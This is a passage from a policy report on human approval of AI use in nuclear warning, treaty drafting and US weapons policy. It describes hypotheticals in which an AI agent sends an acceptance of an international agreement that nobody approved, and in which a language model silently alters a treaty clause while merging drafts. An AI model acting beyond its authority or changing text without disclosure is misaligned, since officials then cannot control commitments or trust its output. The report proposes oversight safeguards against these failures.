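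None of the international commitments is a treaty. According to the Arms Control Association's survey, as of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no agreed definitions or limits for AI in nuclear operations and were not negotiating any. The association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

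For the warning stage, a statute could start with the American practice of looking for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, satellites that detect heat and radars that detect objects. If one AI system combines both streams into a single estimate, an error in that system can make two independent sources appear to agree. The law could require a trained person to see each source separately before the warning reaches the President, and require the briefing to report any disagreement. This would take some of the crew's three minutes, but a person would still judge whether the warning was real, as Petrov did.

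### Alternatives to approval in the last minutes

Even a well-designed approval rule can't give a president much time to think if missiles will land in half an hour. Governments can also write rules in advance, gain more warning time, or keep forces that don't need an immediate order.

Narrow rules set in advance work well for interception. Advance permission to launch nuclear weapons is far more dangerous, whether a government gives it to officers, as Eisenhower did, or to a machine. The best-known semi-automatic system for this is Perimeter, which Russia inherited from the Soviet Union. By most public accounts, leaders would switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, a small crew in a bunker would gain authority to order full retaliation.

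A serious argument for Perimeter is that leaders who are confident of retaliation after their own deaths have less reason to launch in response to an uncertain warning. But the crew would depend on the machine to detect that the government was gone, and would probably have no other way to check. Guerra notes that some experts have become less confident that American forces could survive a first strike and retaliate, which could make a similar American system more attractive.

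An advance rule can also restrict a launch. A President could order that nobody may recommend launching based on only one kind of sensor, or on an AI estimate that no person has checked. Such a rule reduces the risk that a false alarm leads to a launch, without giving a machine any authority. The President could still cancel the rule during an attack, but would have to do so deliberately.

More warning time helps too, but faster detection would add little, since satellites already detect a launch within about a minute. Most of the time that could be saved is in the steps before and after the President's decision. In the timeline above, people take seven minutes to assess the warning and brief the President, and two more to send the order. If software halved both, the President would have about 14 and a half minutes to decide instead of ten. That would be a good use of AI, provided that the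 crews still had enough time to question the warning, though an enemy could cancel the gain by moving submarines closer. Agreements between states can also help. Guerra recommends joint systems for notifying other states of missile launches, which would make a government less likely to mistake a test for an attack.

Nuclear forces that can survive an attack reduce the pressure to decide within minutes. The United States has about 400 land-based nuclear missiles in fixed silos, and an attacker knows where they are. A President who waits may lose them, which creates pressure to launch before the warning is certain. Submarines at sea are very hard to find, so the government can still retaliate with their missiles hours or days after an attack, once it knows who fired and what was hit.

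Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear weapons. Each new prime minister writes letters to the submarine commanders with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. The letters are a form of predelegation, but the prime minister decides what they say when no missile is in the air, and a commander must conclude that the government has been destroyed before opening one.

Waiting also has risks. An attack could kill the President and the successors or cut the links to the submarines, and better sensors, perhaps with AI, might one day make submarines easier to find. Supporters of land-based missiles also argue that an attacker would have to use hundreds of warheads to destroy the silos, and that this makes an attack less likely. The United States could keep those missiles and still stop planning to launch them on warning alone. It would have to accept that it might lose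 many of them, and spend more on command posts and communications that can survive a first strike. A President who trusted those communications could wait to see whether any warheads exploded before responding to a doubtful warning.

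## Approval of treaties and other international commitments

Governments usually have months to read an agreement before it binds them, and American procedure already requires people to approve it at several points. These checks are fairly good at establishing who may sign and whether a translation is accurate, but weaker at detecting a clause that changed during drafting, which is the mistake a language model is most likely to introduce.

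### From permission to negotiate to the report to Congress

The State Department manages most approval of treaties and other international commitments through its Circular 175 procedure, named after a departmental circular of December 1955. The rules are in *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), a chapter of the department's Foreign Affairs Manual. According to *Procedure for making and ratifying international agreements*, a negotiator needs written authorisation from the Secretary of State, or an officer the Secretary has specifically authorised, before opening talks on a treaty or a significant executive agreement. One purpose of the procedure, according to a 1985 version of the manual, is to have that person approve the objectives of each negotiation.

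Other agencies must also consult the State Department. The department's *Publication, Coordination, and Reporting of International Agreements* (2023) requires an agency that wants to start talks to send a draft or a detailed summary and explain which law allows the agreement. When the agency wants to conclude the agreement, it must send the text. The department tries to respond within 30 days, and the agency may not go ahead until this consultation is complete.

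Shortly before an agreement is signed, a language officer must certify in a signed memorandum that any foreign-language version has the same meaning as the English "in all substantive respects". The State Department manual also directs negotiators to check at this stage that the documents prepared for signature match the agreed texts.

Under Article 7 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a person can express a state's consent to a treaty by producing *full powers*, a document from the state's authorities that names the person as its representative. The document isn't needed if the states' practice shows that they don't require it. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers never need it. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country without full powers, but normally needs them to bind the state. The United States has never ratified the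 convention but treats much of it as customary law.

An agreement also needs a basis in American law. A treaty needs the Senate's consent, while an executive agreement can rest on a statute, an earlier treaty or the President's own constitutional powers. *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (Bradley, 2024) cites a State Department count of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Almost all new binding agreements are executive agreements, so the Senate rarely holds a treaty vote, the most demanding approval in the system.

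For other agreements, Congress relies mainly on notification. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 requires the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of executive agreements. A 2022 amendment requires the Secretary to do this every month and to describe in detail the legal authority for each agreement. The reports now include signed agreements that are not yet in force. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) points out that this gives Congress a chance to restrict an agreement before it binds the country.

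The 2022 amendment also extended the act to some non-binding instruments. The Secretary must report such an instrument if it could reasonably be expected to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of either foreign affairs committee asks for it in writing. In April 2025 the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the arrangements under which El Salvador was detaining people deported from the United States. The Secretary included the diplomatic notes in the next month's report to the committee.

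The amendment exempts any non-binding instrument that rests on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. Legal scholars cited by the Congressional Research Service think this exemption may cover many instruments. The act also requires officials to write down the substance of a binding oral agreement but doesn't clearly require it for a non-binding one. If the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Trump met Xi was oral and non-binding, the law may not require anyone to write it down.

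An agreement can take effect without any response from Congress, so none of this reporting is an approval requirement. Past compliance was also poor. Bradley and two other law professors examined nearly 30 years of reports up to early 2017 and found that many were late or missing, and that some of the legal authority claimed was highly doubtful. Bradley considers the 2022 changes the most sweeping transparency reform in this field in fifty years, but wrote too early to judge their results.

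### What AI does in a negotiation

AI can already help at every stage of this process, although most of the public evidence concerns general office tools. For analysis, the State Department has Northstar, which uses AI to generate insights into the global information environment, according to BABL AI's *State Department Unveils Enterprise Data and AI Strategy to Transform U.S. Diplomacy*. A negotiator could use such a tool to see how the foreign press is reacting to a proposal. StateChat can summarise unclassified cables and earlier agreements.

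The Futures Lab at CSIS has built some of the best-known tools for *simulation*. Its Strategic Headwinds program uses a language model trained on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about the positions of the two sides in the war in Ukraine to look for terms that both might accept. This could help a negotiator find a compromise that nobody had considered. But the training data may not include a government's real minimum terms, because past treaties record only what governments finally accepted and news articles report what they say in public. There appears to be no public evidence that the United States has based an agreement on such a simulation.

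*Drafting* and *translation* are better documented, since employees already use StateChat for both. According to Government Executive, they also use it to ask about the Foreign Affairs Manual, so an officer might learn the steps of Circular 175 from the same chatbot that drafted the agreement. *Comparing texts* is an obvious further use. Any current language model can list the differences between two drafts, but it may miss one that ordinary comparison software, which marks every changed word, would catch.

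The choice of model also affects how current the chatbot's information is. Early in 2026, the Department removed Claude from StateChat on the President's orders and moved to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Briefly's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, this moved the cutoff for the chatbot's data back from June 2025 to May 2024. Older data may not show that a partner country has since changed its constitution or left a treaty. The Department may well have changed models again, but officers who rely on the tool need to know how recent its data is when they use it.

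The Department's AI rules for its staff are mostly general. Staff must keep classified material out of StateChat. The Technology Modernization Fund mentions training and standards on permitted and forbidden uses of the tools, but doesn't list those uses. The Department's 2026 playbook mostly advises other agencies on introducing these tools. According to Nextgov's *State department releases playbook for generative AI* (2026), the playbook recommends widening access gradually and holding office hours where users can give feedback.

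Government-wide rules don't fill the gap. The Department's earlier plan, Graviss's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024), followed a White House memorandum that the Trump administration replaced with M-25-21 in April 2025. M-25-21 requires testing, training and human oversight for "high-impact" AI (roughly, AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety). That probably doesn't include a model that drafts a clause for a diplomat to edit, and the memorandum excludes national security systems. The regulations on international agreements don't mention AI.

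Some diplomats do check the chatbot's output. Executive Gov reported that in a 2025 survey of StateChat users, some of the regular users who had saved no time gave verifying the output as one reason. But participation was voluntary, and the Department said that nobody should draw statistical conclusions from the 2,706 usable responses. The survey can't show how often officers send out drafts without checking them.

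### One altered clause

To see what the existing approvals would catch, suppose the Pentagon is negotiating an executive agreement with another country on sharing military equipment and training. The text is in English and the other country's language. One clause requires each country in a crisis to supply the other with "such equipment as it considers necessary". After a late round of talks, an American officer asks a language model to merge both sides' edits into a clean copy. The model does so but also shortens the phrase to "such equipment as is necessary". Nobody notices, and both delegations accept the clean copy as the agreed text.

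The original clause let each government decide what to send. Under the new clause, a partner that is attacked could argue that the United States is legally required to send it missile interceptors, even if American forces are short of them.

The State Department can't catch this change when it approves negotiation, because it gives that approval months earlier, after reading the first draft or a summary. It has a better chance when it approves conclusion of the agreement, because its lawyers then receive the altered text. An experienced lawyer might question "considers necessary", a familiar way to preserve a government's discretion. But nothing in the forty-page document shows that the text has changed, and the lawyer is mainly checking the legal authority and the fit with foreign policy.

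The regulations also require an agency to explain how it would pay for goods beyond its approved budget. The altered clause may create such a commitment, but Pentagon officials won't mention it because they don't know about it.

The language officer then compares the two versions. Both have the same meaning because the translator worked from the altered English, so the officer truthfully certifies that they match. The negotiators check the documents prepared for signature against the agreed text, and these also match. Full powers would establish that the signer has authority to sign, but not what the signer had read.

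Congress receives the text within weeks of signature, and a committee lawyer might question the clause. If the agreement isn't yet in force, the administration can still ask the partner to correct it. The public is unlikely to help, because the act exempts agreements on logistics support and military operations from publication. If the agreement had been a treaty, Senate staff would have studied it before ratification, and the Senate could have made its consent conditional on an interpretation that restored the American government's discretion.

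In this example, the review before conclusion is the only approval before signature with a good chance of catching the error, and that chance depends on whether the reviewer can see what has changed since a person last approved the text. The result would be different if the change entered at another point.

| Where the wording changes | Check most likely to catch it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
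| First draft, before talks | Approval to negotiate | The full draft, not just a summary |
| Clean copy during talks | Approval to conclude | A marked comparison with the last approved draft |
| Translation only | Language officer's certificate | An officer who reads both languages closely |
| Documents prepared for signature | Negotiators' final comparison | An agreed text that nobody has altered |
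| Non-binding defence memorandum | Possibly none | A new rule, because the language certificate and the report to Congress don't apply |

The United States would have little recourse under international law after the agreement took effect. Article 48 of the Vienna Convention lets a state cancel its consent because of an error only if the error concerns a fact or situation that was an essential basis of that consent. The state loses this right if its own conduct contributed to the error. Here an American officer's software made the change, and American lawyers had the text for weeks.

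The International Court of Justice was similarly strict in 1962, when Thailand argued that a map placing the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia was wrong. The court rejected the argument partly because the Thai officials who received the map could have seen the problem themselves.

If both governments agree that the text misstates what they agreed, they can correct it under Article 79. But the partner government might well refuse. Its negotiators could say that they had read the clause, liked it and assumed that the Americans meant it.

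### Can an AI agent's message bind a state?

In that example, people at least agreed to the text and signed it. A harder case would be an AI agent that exchanges drafts with a foreign ministry and then sends a message accepting the deal. The State Department doesn't appear close to this. It wants agents that act for employees, but the example Government Executive reported was submitting a leave request.

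Article 7 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties is a fairly clear obstacle to software concluding a treaty, because only a "person" can represent a state, and full powers, the document authorising a representative, designate a person or persons. No government is known to have issued full powers to software. Under Article 8, an act to conclude a treaty by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Article 8 was written for human beings, but it would be odd if a program could bind a state when an unauthorised ambassador could not.

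The words "later confirms" weaken this protection, because confirmation need not be formal. The UN lawyers who drafted the rule thought that a state could confirm an unauthorised act by behaving as if it were valid. They mentioned a 1951 convention on the names of cheeses, which one delegate signed for both Norway and Sweden although he apparently had authority only from Norway. Both countries later ratified it, which confirmed his signature. If an AI agent accepted an equipment deal and the Pentagon began shipping the equipment, the partner could argue that the United States had confirmed the agreement.

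Whether the United States has consented to an agreement also depends on what the AI agent did. If the Secretary of State decides to accept the agreement and the agent only sends the note, the consent is the Secretary's, as it is when someone else operates an autopen. If the agent accepts by itself and sends the note from the Secretary's official account, the other government sees a normal message from someone who can bind the state without producing full powers. The United States would have a good argument that no authorised person had consented, but it would have to persuade that government, and perhaps a court, that the Secretary's message was not genuine.

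Articles 46 and 47 suggest how hard that could be. Under Article 46, a state can't escape an agreement by showing that it broke its own law on who may conclude treaties, unless the violation was "manifest" and the rule was of fundamental importance. Nigeria argued in a case against Cameroon that its head of state had signed a 1975 maritime boundary declaration without the approval its constitution required. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it. The court added that governments have no general duty to keep track of each other's constitutional law.

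Under Article 47, if a government tells its representative not to accept a certain term and the representative accepts it anyway, the consent still stands unless the government had notified the other side of the restriction beforehand. By analogy, an instruction in an AI agent's settings such as "never agree to supply interceptors" would give the government little protection if the other state did not know about it.

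The two articles assume that a person has expressed the state's consent, so the United States could reply that they don't apply when only a machine has done so. This is probably the better reading, but no international court appears to have ruled on it. An AI agent's message is unlikely to bind a state by itself. The risk is much greater if the message appears to come from a minister and officials act on it before anyone discovers that it didn't.

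An AI agent, or even a note-taking chatbot, could also help create a binding commitment without accepting anything itself. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement. Bahrain's minister said he had never intended to conclude one, but the court relied on the text. The American regulations also focus on a document's substance, and they specifically mention an "agreed minute" as a possible international agreement. If a model's summary changes "the ministers discussed opening the port" to "the parties shall open the port", and the ministers sign it, the summary may be a treaty.

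### How commercial law treats automated agreements

Commercial law takes nearly the opposite position. In 2024 the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can copy into their own law. Under it, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed each action of the automated system that formed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another method, the system's actions are attributed to the person who uses it to carry them out, so a company that lets software order steel is normally responsible for the order.

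Under an exception in the model law, the other party can't rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. For example, a supplier who receives an order for 10,000 times the usual amount of steel can't simply hold the buyer to it.

Commercial contracts are only an analogy for treaties. A company can usually pay for a bad contract and move on, but a treaty can commit a whole population for decades, and often no court can hear a dispute about it. These are good reasons to keep the requirement for an authorised person. The exception for surprises would still make sense between states, because a ministry that receives an astonishing concession ought to ask whether a person approved it.

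The two areas of law can also overlap in defence deals. Under the American regulations, a loan agreement for foreign military sales is not an international agreement if US law governs all of it. If a government let an AI agent handle such contracts, ordinary contract law could apply, and the government could be held responsible for the agent's actions much more readily than under treaty law.

### Possible additions to the procedure

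The State Department could require agencies to attach a marked comparison with the last approved draft to every request for approval to conclude an agreement. Ordinary comparison software can produce one, and in the example it would have led the reviewing lawyer to the altered clause, whether a person or a model made the change. Disclosing that AI helped with the draft would also take little effort and would prompt the lawyer to read more carefully, but it would not have shown which clause had changed, and lawyers would soon ignore a notice that appeared on nearly every file.

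The file should still record which model someone used and for what, because this would help investigators find other agreements with the same fault. Telling the other government is more debatable, because it could encourage both sides to check the text but might also reveal how the American team prepares its positions. A short joint statement that people on both sides had compared the final text would provide most of the benefit without that risk.

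A stronger measure would be a lawyer's certificate that someone has read the final text in every language. The existing certificate covers only whether the versions agree. Such agreement is important. In the Treaty of Wuchale, which Italy and Ethiopia signed in 1889, the Amharic version said that Ethiopia *could* use Italy's help in dealing with other powers, while the Italian version in effect *required* it to. Italy claimed a protectorate on that basis, and the dispute led to war in 1895.

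One person usually can't certify both language versions of a treaty, because few American lawyers can read a language such as Amharic. The lawyer should certify that they have read the whole English text and approved each change since the last authorised draft. A language officer should certify that they have read the other version in full, without relying only on a machine translation. A model that checks its own translation could repeat the same mistake.

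Having a lawyer read every executive agreement would be manageable. The State Department's figures for 1939 to 1989 average about 234 agreements a year. At four hours each, reading them would take roughly 940 hours, or about half a working year for one person. Commanders in the Iran war had to approve more targets on the first day alone than this yearly number of agreements. Careful human reading is therefore much easier to require for agreements than for targets, and a government can hardly object that it has no time for it.

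The certificate could still become a formality. To test for this, the State Department could occasionally give reviewers a practice agreement with an altered clause, well before any real signing, and see whether they catch the change.

**A ban on AI agents conveying consent** would mostly confirm what Article 7 of the Vienna Convention already implies, but it would give American officials a clear rule. The main difficulty is the word "convey", since email servers and autopens also convey consent in some sense. The rule could instead require a named officer to release every message that accepts, changes or ends an international commitment. An agent could prepare the message and propose a time to send it, but the officer would have to open and approve the exact text. The ban should also cover non-binding commitments, because the Convention doesn't.

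A purely domestic ban might not help in a dispute with another state, for the reasons Nigeria's case illustrates. The regulations on agreements even provide that violating them doesn't affect an agreement's validity. The United States could strengthen its position by telling other governments in a diplomatic note that no automated message expresses its consent unless a named officer confirms it. A partner that had received the note could not easily claim to have relied on an agent's message in good faith.

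Such a note would provide a standard way to confirm messages, which would help protect against fraud as well as malfunctioning agents. In 2025 an impostor used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice in messages to at least three foreign ministers.

Finally, **a threshold for minor agreements** would keep the new duties from delaying routine work. The existing regulations already don't treat minor or trivial undertakings as international agreements. NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, describes a streamlined version of Circular 175 for "routine scientific or technical agreements". The State Department can also hold one consultation for a class of similar agreements, after which an agency only has to send the department each draft at least 20 days before concluding the agreement.

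A changed clause can turn a minor agreement into an important one, so officials should apply any threshold to the final text. This is easy for standard agreements because software can compare the final version with the approved template. Any difference beyond names, dates and amounts within a set limit would send the agreement back for full review. Otherwise, it could go ahead on a junior officer's signature.

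All four additions would have a serious gap if they applied only to binding agreements, because officials who found them inconvenient could use non-binding memoranda, which have already become much more common. Non-binding defence memoranda need the most attention, because Congress may never see them and no language officer has to certify them. At a minimum, a person should read the final text of any such memorandum that concerns the use of force, and the Pentagon should keep a list of them that the committees can inspect.

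### Section 230 of the defence bill

Congress is trying to speed up part of the process. Section 230 of the compromise defence bill from the U.S. House of Representatives covers a "modified and streamlined process" for certain international agreements. Section 214 of the Senate's version, which Bill Sponsor reproduces, has the same title.

The Senate text covers agreements on science and technology cooperation, including memoranda of understanding and project agreements. The Secretary of Defense would have 30 days after the bill became law to issue the new process. The process would have to delegate authority "to the maximum extent practicable", minimise administrative tasks, eliminate duplicative reviews and set reasonable time limits for coordination inside the Pentagon. It would also have to comply with all other statutory requirements.

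If section 230 works in the same way, the main legal checks will remain. The Pentagon will still have to consult the Secretary of State before it signs a binding agreement, and the Secretary of State will still have to report the agreement to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities of Secretary of State* also gives the Secretary primary responsibility for overseeing all major science and technology agreements with other countries. The language certificate comes from a State Department regulation rather than a statute, so the Senate's clause on statutory requirements doesn't expressly protect it. But the regulation binds every agency, and the Secretary of Defense can't repeal it.

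The changes would take place inside the Pentagon, where a more junior official might approve the text and fewer people might read it first. There are good arguments for this, since a project to test a new radio with an ally can wait months for signatures that add nothing, and several offices may ask the same question. Faster agreements could also help allies share test data on military AI.

The Pentagon could mistake a useful second review for duplication. A second lawyer adds little by reading the same clean copy as the first, but a reviewer who compares that copy with the last approved draft could find the altered clause. The Secretary could protect this check by defining a review as duplicative only if it both addresses the same question and uses the same documents as an earlier one.

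The Senate text does not mention AI, but an official who must meet a deadline with fewer staff has a reason to let a model draft the agreement and summarise it for the person who signs. Congress could reduce the risk that an agreement is signed unread by adding to the Secretary's list a requirement that a named person read the final text and every change to it before anyone signs. Reading a short project agreement based on a standard template might take less than an hour.

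## Choosing between a statute, an executive order and other instruments

The State Department can drop its language certificate by changing its own regulations, but only Congress can repeal the duty to report agreements. Anyone drafting an approval requirement also has to choose an instrument. Depending on that choice, the same wording could last for months or decades, bind one department or the whole government, and be easy or impossible to enforce.

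### Directive 3000.09 and its waivers

The Pentagon already requires approval for some weapons under Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter issued in 2012 as Deputy Secretary of Defense. The Department of Defense's current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both approvals. The Under Secretary for research joins them before development, and the Under Secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding.

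The Deputy Secretary can waive most of this review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense explained after the 2023 update. In 2019 a spokesperson told the same outlet that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. Outsiders could not tell whether this was because no project was both autonomous and lethal enough to need it or because officials had granted waivers. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) found that the department was still largely unwilling to discuss how it applies the directive to particular weapons.

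The Secretary of Defense can strengthen a directive's review requirement, or abolish it, with one signature. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If the Secretary adopted that definition, tools like Maven might need senior review.

Congress has partly addressed the secrecy around waivers. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees in writing of any waiver under the directive or any successor. The Institute for Law & AI lists this among the year's notable AI provisions.

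The notice covers only waivers and doesn't give the committees power to stop the weapon. If a new directive no longer required the review, officials would have nothing to waive and so nothing to report. Congress could fix this by requiring notice of any autonomous weapon that the forces receive without the reviews in the 2023 text, even if the directive has since changed.

### Presidential memoranda and executive orders

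President Joe Biden issued NSM-25, a memorandum on AI in national security, in October 2024, along with the framework that kept a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which almost certainly includes the framework. Biden's limits lasted about 19 months. The Trump administration promised the nuclear treaty conference in May that it would keep a human in the loop, and that promise still stands, but it is only a political commitment.

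Trump's memorandum required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December there was no public sign of a new version. Yearly review makes sense for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each Secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules, and officers may have to retrain whenever the rules change.

The published memorandum does not require a person to approve an attack. It calls for AI that is "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, so a human on the loop would be enough. A less prominent clause is more promising for human oversight than the rest. It orders a policy for AI in national security systems that follows M-25-21, the civilian guidance, as far as appropriate. This could extend that guidance's rules on human oversight to systems it now exempts.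 A classified annex, also due in September, might contain stricter or looser rules.

Experts interpret the memorandum differently. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups it with a 2 June executive order on AI security and sees the administration as more careful. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* emphasises faster adoption and the Biden restrictions that Trump revoked. CFR's account is closer to the text on human approval, because the memorandum removes one explicit requirement and adds none publicly.

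An executive order would have no more legal force than a national security memorandum. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same force whatever its title, and that it stays in effect after the President leaves office unless it says otherwise. The practical difference is that the government normally publishes executive orders, while a national security memorandum can be secret.

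Some orders last a long time. Gerald Ford banned political assassination by executive order in 1976, and every later President has kept a version of the ban. But the order doesn't define assassination, and government lawyers hold that it does not cover lawful self-defence. It did not stop Trump from ordering the drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in 2020. An order requiring "human approval" could likewise stay in force while government lawyers interpret it more and more narrowly.

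Presidents can also depart from an order without telling anyone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed Justice Department advice that a President who acts against an executive order has thereby modified or waived it and need not publish a new one.

A President can issue an order or memorandum in a day, and it can reach agencies that the Senate bills do not cover. NSPM-11, for example, is addressed to the State Department and the CIA as well as the Pentagon. An order is also well suited to rules about the President's own briefings, such as a duty to say which claims rest on AI, because no one could object that Congress was interfering.

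### Statutes and funding conditions

A statute binds later Presidents until Congress repeals it or it expires. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) quotes Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, who argues for a statute because the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or "quietly" revise a directive. Tsotniashvili also thinks that writing the directive into law would not be enough, since it might preserve the appearance of human control while the substance erodes.

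A new statute needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Attaching the approval requirement to the yearly defence act helps, because members of both parties want that act to pass. Congress overrode Trump's veto of the fiscal 2021 act on 1 January 2021.

Statutes are also slow to change. If Congress had written a detailed test for image-recognition software into law in 2018, the test would not have covered language models. The statute should therefore set out what ought not to change, chiefly who approves, what they approve and what record they leave. The tests can go in a directive, if the Secretary has to send Congress any change some weeks before it takes effect.

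**A funding condition** is a statute that restricts what the government may spend money on. In 1973 Congress banned spending on combat in or over Indochina after 15 August, and American bombing of Cambodia stopped on that date. Officials who knowingly violate such a ban can go to prison under the Antideficiency Act, although prosecutors appear never to have charged anyone. Agencies must report violations to the President and Congress.

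Funding restrictions are a less reliable way to control software than to control bombing. A model that the Pentagon already licenses costs almost nothing extra to use for one more purpose, so spending that violates a ban on "funds for AI targeting" could be hard to trace. The condition should apply to something that clearly costs money. For example, Congress could bar the use of funds to deploy a targeting system until a named Under Secretary has approved it in writing. Conditions in appropriations acts usually expire after a year, so members would have to win the same vote again to keep the condition in force.

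### Supplier contracts and the Anthropic dispute

A company that sells an AI model can limit the model's use by contract, without a vote in Congress. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main test of whether such limits can replace a law.

Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon twice designated the company a supply-chain risk, under different laws. The Pentagon uses this label for suppliers that it regards as a danger to its systems. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks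 the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That seriously weakens contract terms as a safeguard, because a supplier that can't see or stop a forbidden use can only sue or end the contract. NSPM-11 now makes the government's position general policy. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade a system that the forces depend on and, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

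The government reasonably argues that a commander can't rely on software that a company might switch off during an operation, and that voters did not choose Anthropic to decide how the country fights. These are reasons for elected officials to set the limits, not reasons to have no limits.

Anthropic's terms would also have left most of the problem unaddressed. A ban on autonomous weapons doesn't stop an officer from approving a list of recommended targets without reading it. The buyer can switch suppliers too, as the State Department did when it replaced Claude in StateChat, and the next company may impose fewer restrictions.

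Contracts are better at supporting an approval requirement than at replacing one. The Pentagon can use them to obtain the test results, known failures, usage logs and old model versions that approving officials and investigators need. NSPM-11 says that no company should be able to modify a system materially without the government's knowledge and approval. If the Pentagon enforces this, a supplier will not be able to quietly replace a model that an Under Secretary has approved.

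| Instrument | How long it lasts | Whom it binds | How public it is | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department directive | Until the department changes it | One department | Often published, but reviews and waivers are not | Superiors and inspectors |
| Presidential memorandum | Until a President changes it | Agencies the President chooses | Can be partly or wholly secret | The President |
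| Executive order | Until a President changes or waives it | Agencies the President chooses | Normally published | The President |
| Statute | Until it expires or Congress repeals it | The executive branch, within constitutional limits | Public, sometimes with secret reports | Congress, and occasionally courts |
| Funding condition | Often one year | Officials who spend the money | Mostly public | Congress, auditors and, in theory, prosecutors |
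| Supplier contract | The contract's term | The company and the agency | Mostly secret | The company and the agency |

### How far Congress can bind the President

In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts still assess presidential power using the three categories from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A President's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and uncertain when Congress has been silent. It is at its "lowest ebb" when the President acts against the will of Congress, and the President can then win only if the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

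Congress has been silent about most AI-assisted decisions, so Presidents now act in the uncertain middle category. A President who ignored a clear approval statute would be in the weakest position. Clear wording is therefore important, because a President's lawyers could treat the "should not" of section 1638, on nuclear safeguards, as advice, but would find "may not" much harder to dismiss that way.

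The President would probably reply that the commander-in-chief power is exclusive, and to some extent it is. Most lawyers agree that Congress can't direct a battalion's movements during a battle. But the Constitution also lets Congress fund the armed forces and make rules for their "government and regulation", and Congress has long used that power to regulate discipline, prisoners and weapons. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), the Supreme Court held that, even in wartime, George W. Bush could not try a Guantánamo prisoner before a military commission that broke rules Congress had set.

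How safe an approval requirement is therefore depends on what it controls:

- Requiring approval of a *system* before deployment is on firm ground, since Congress decides which weapons to buy and on what conditions.
- Requiring a commander to approve *each attack* is probably valid as a general rule for the forces. It becomes more doubtful if it prevents the forces from answering an attack in progress, so it should have an emergency exception.
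- A rule for *starting a war* rests on Congress's own power to declare war, but it can't take away the President's power to repel a sudden attack.
- A law that let the Secretary of Defense block the President's order would be the most vulnerable, because it would put a subordinate above the commander-in-chief. The Secretary could instead certify facts, such as whether the forecasting model had passed its tests, and leave the decision to the President.

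Congress has less power over diplomacy. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let Americans born in Jerusalem list Israel as their birthplace on their passports, because only the President can recognise foreign governments and their territory. The Court declined to give the President unlimited power over foreign affairs, but the executive branch also claims sole control of negotiations, citing a 1936 opinion in which the Court said that the President "alone negotiates".

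Even Congress's control of spending may not settle such a dispute. In 2011 Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on bilateral activities with China. The office hosted Chinese officials anyway, spending about $3,500, after the Justice Department advised that the ban could not constitutionally apply to this kind of diplomacy. Congress's auditors concluded that the office had broken the law, but no one was punished.

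A statute on AI and international commitments should not specify who may negotiate or what they may offer. A duty to keep a marked copy of each draft and report it to Congress resembles the Case-Zablocki Act, which Presidents have accepted for half a century. A ban on concluding an agreement until a lawyer has read it is more open to challenge when the agreement rests on the President's powers alone. The President could impose that ban by executive order without constitutional difficulty.

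### Committee objections and joint resolutions

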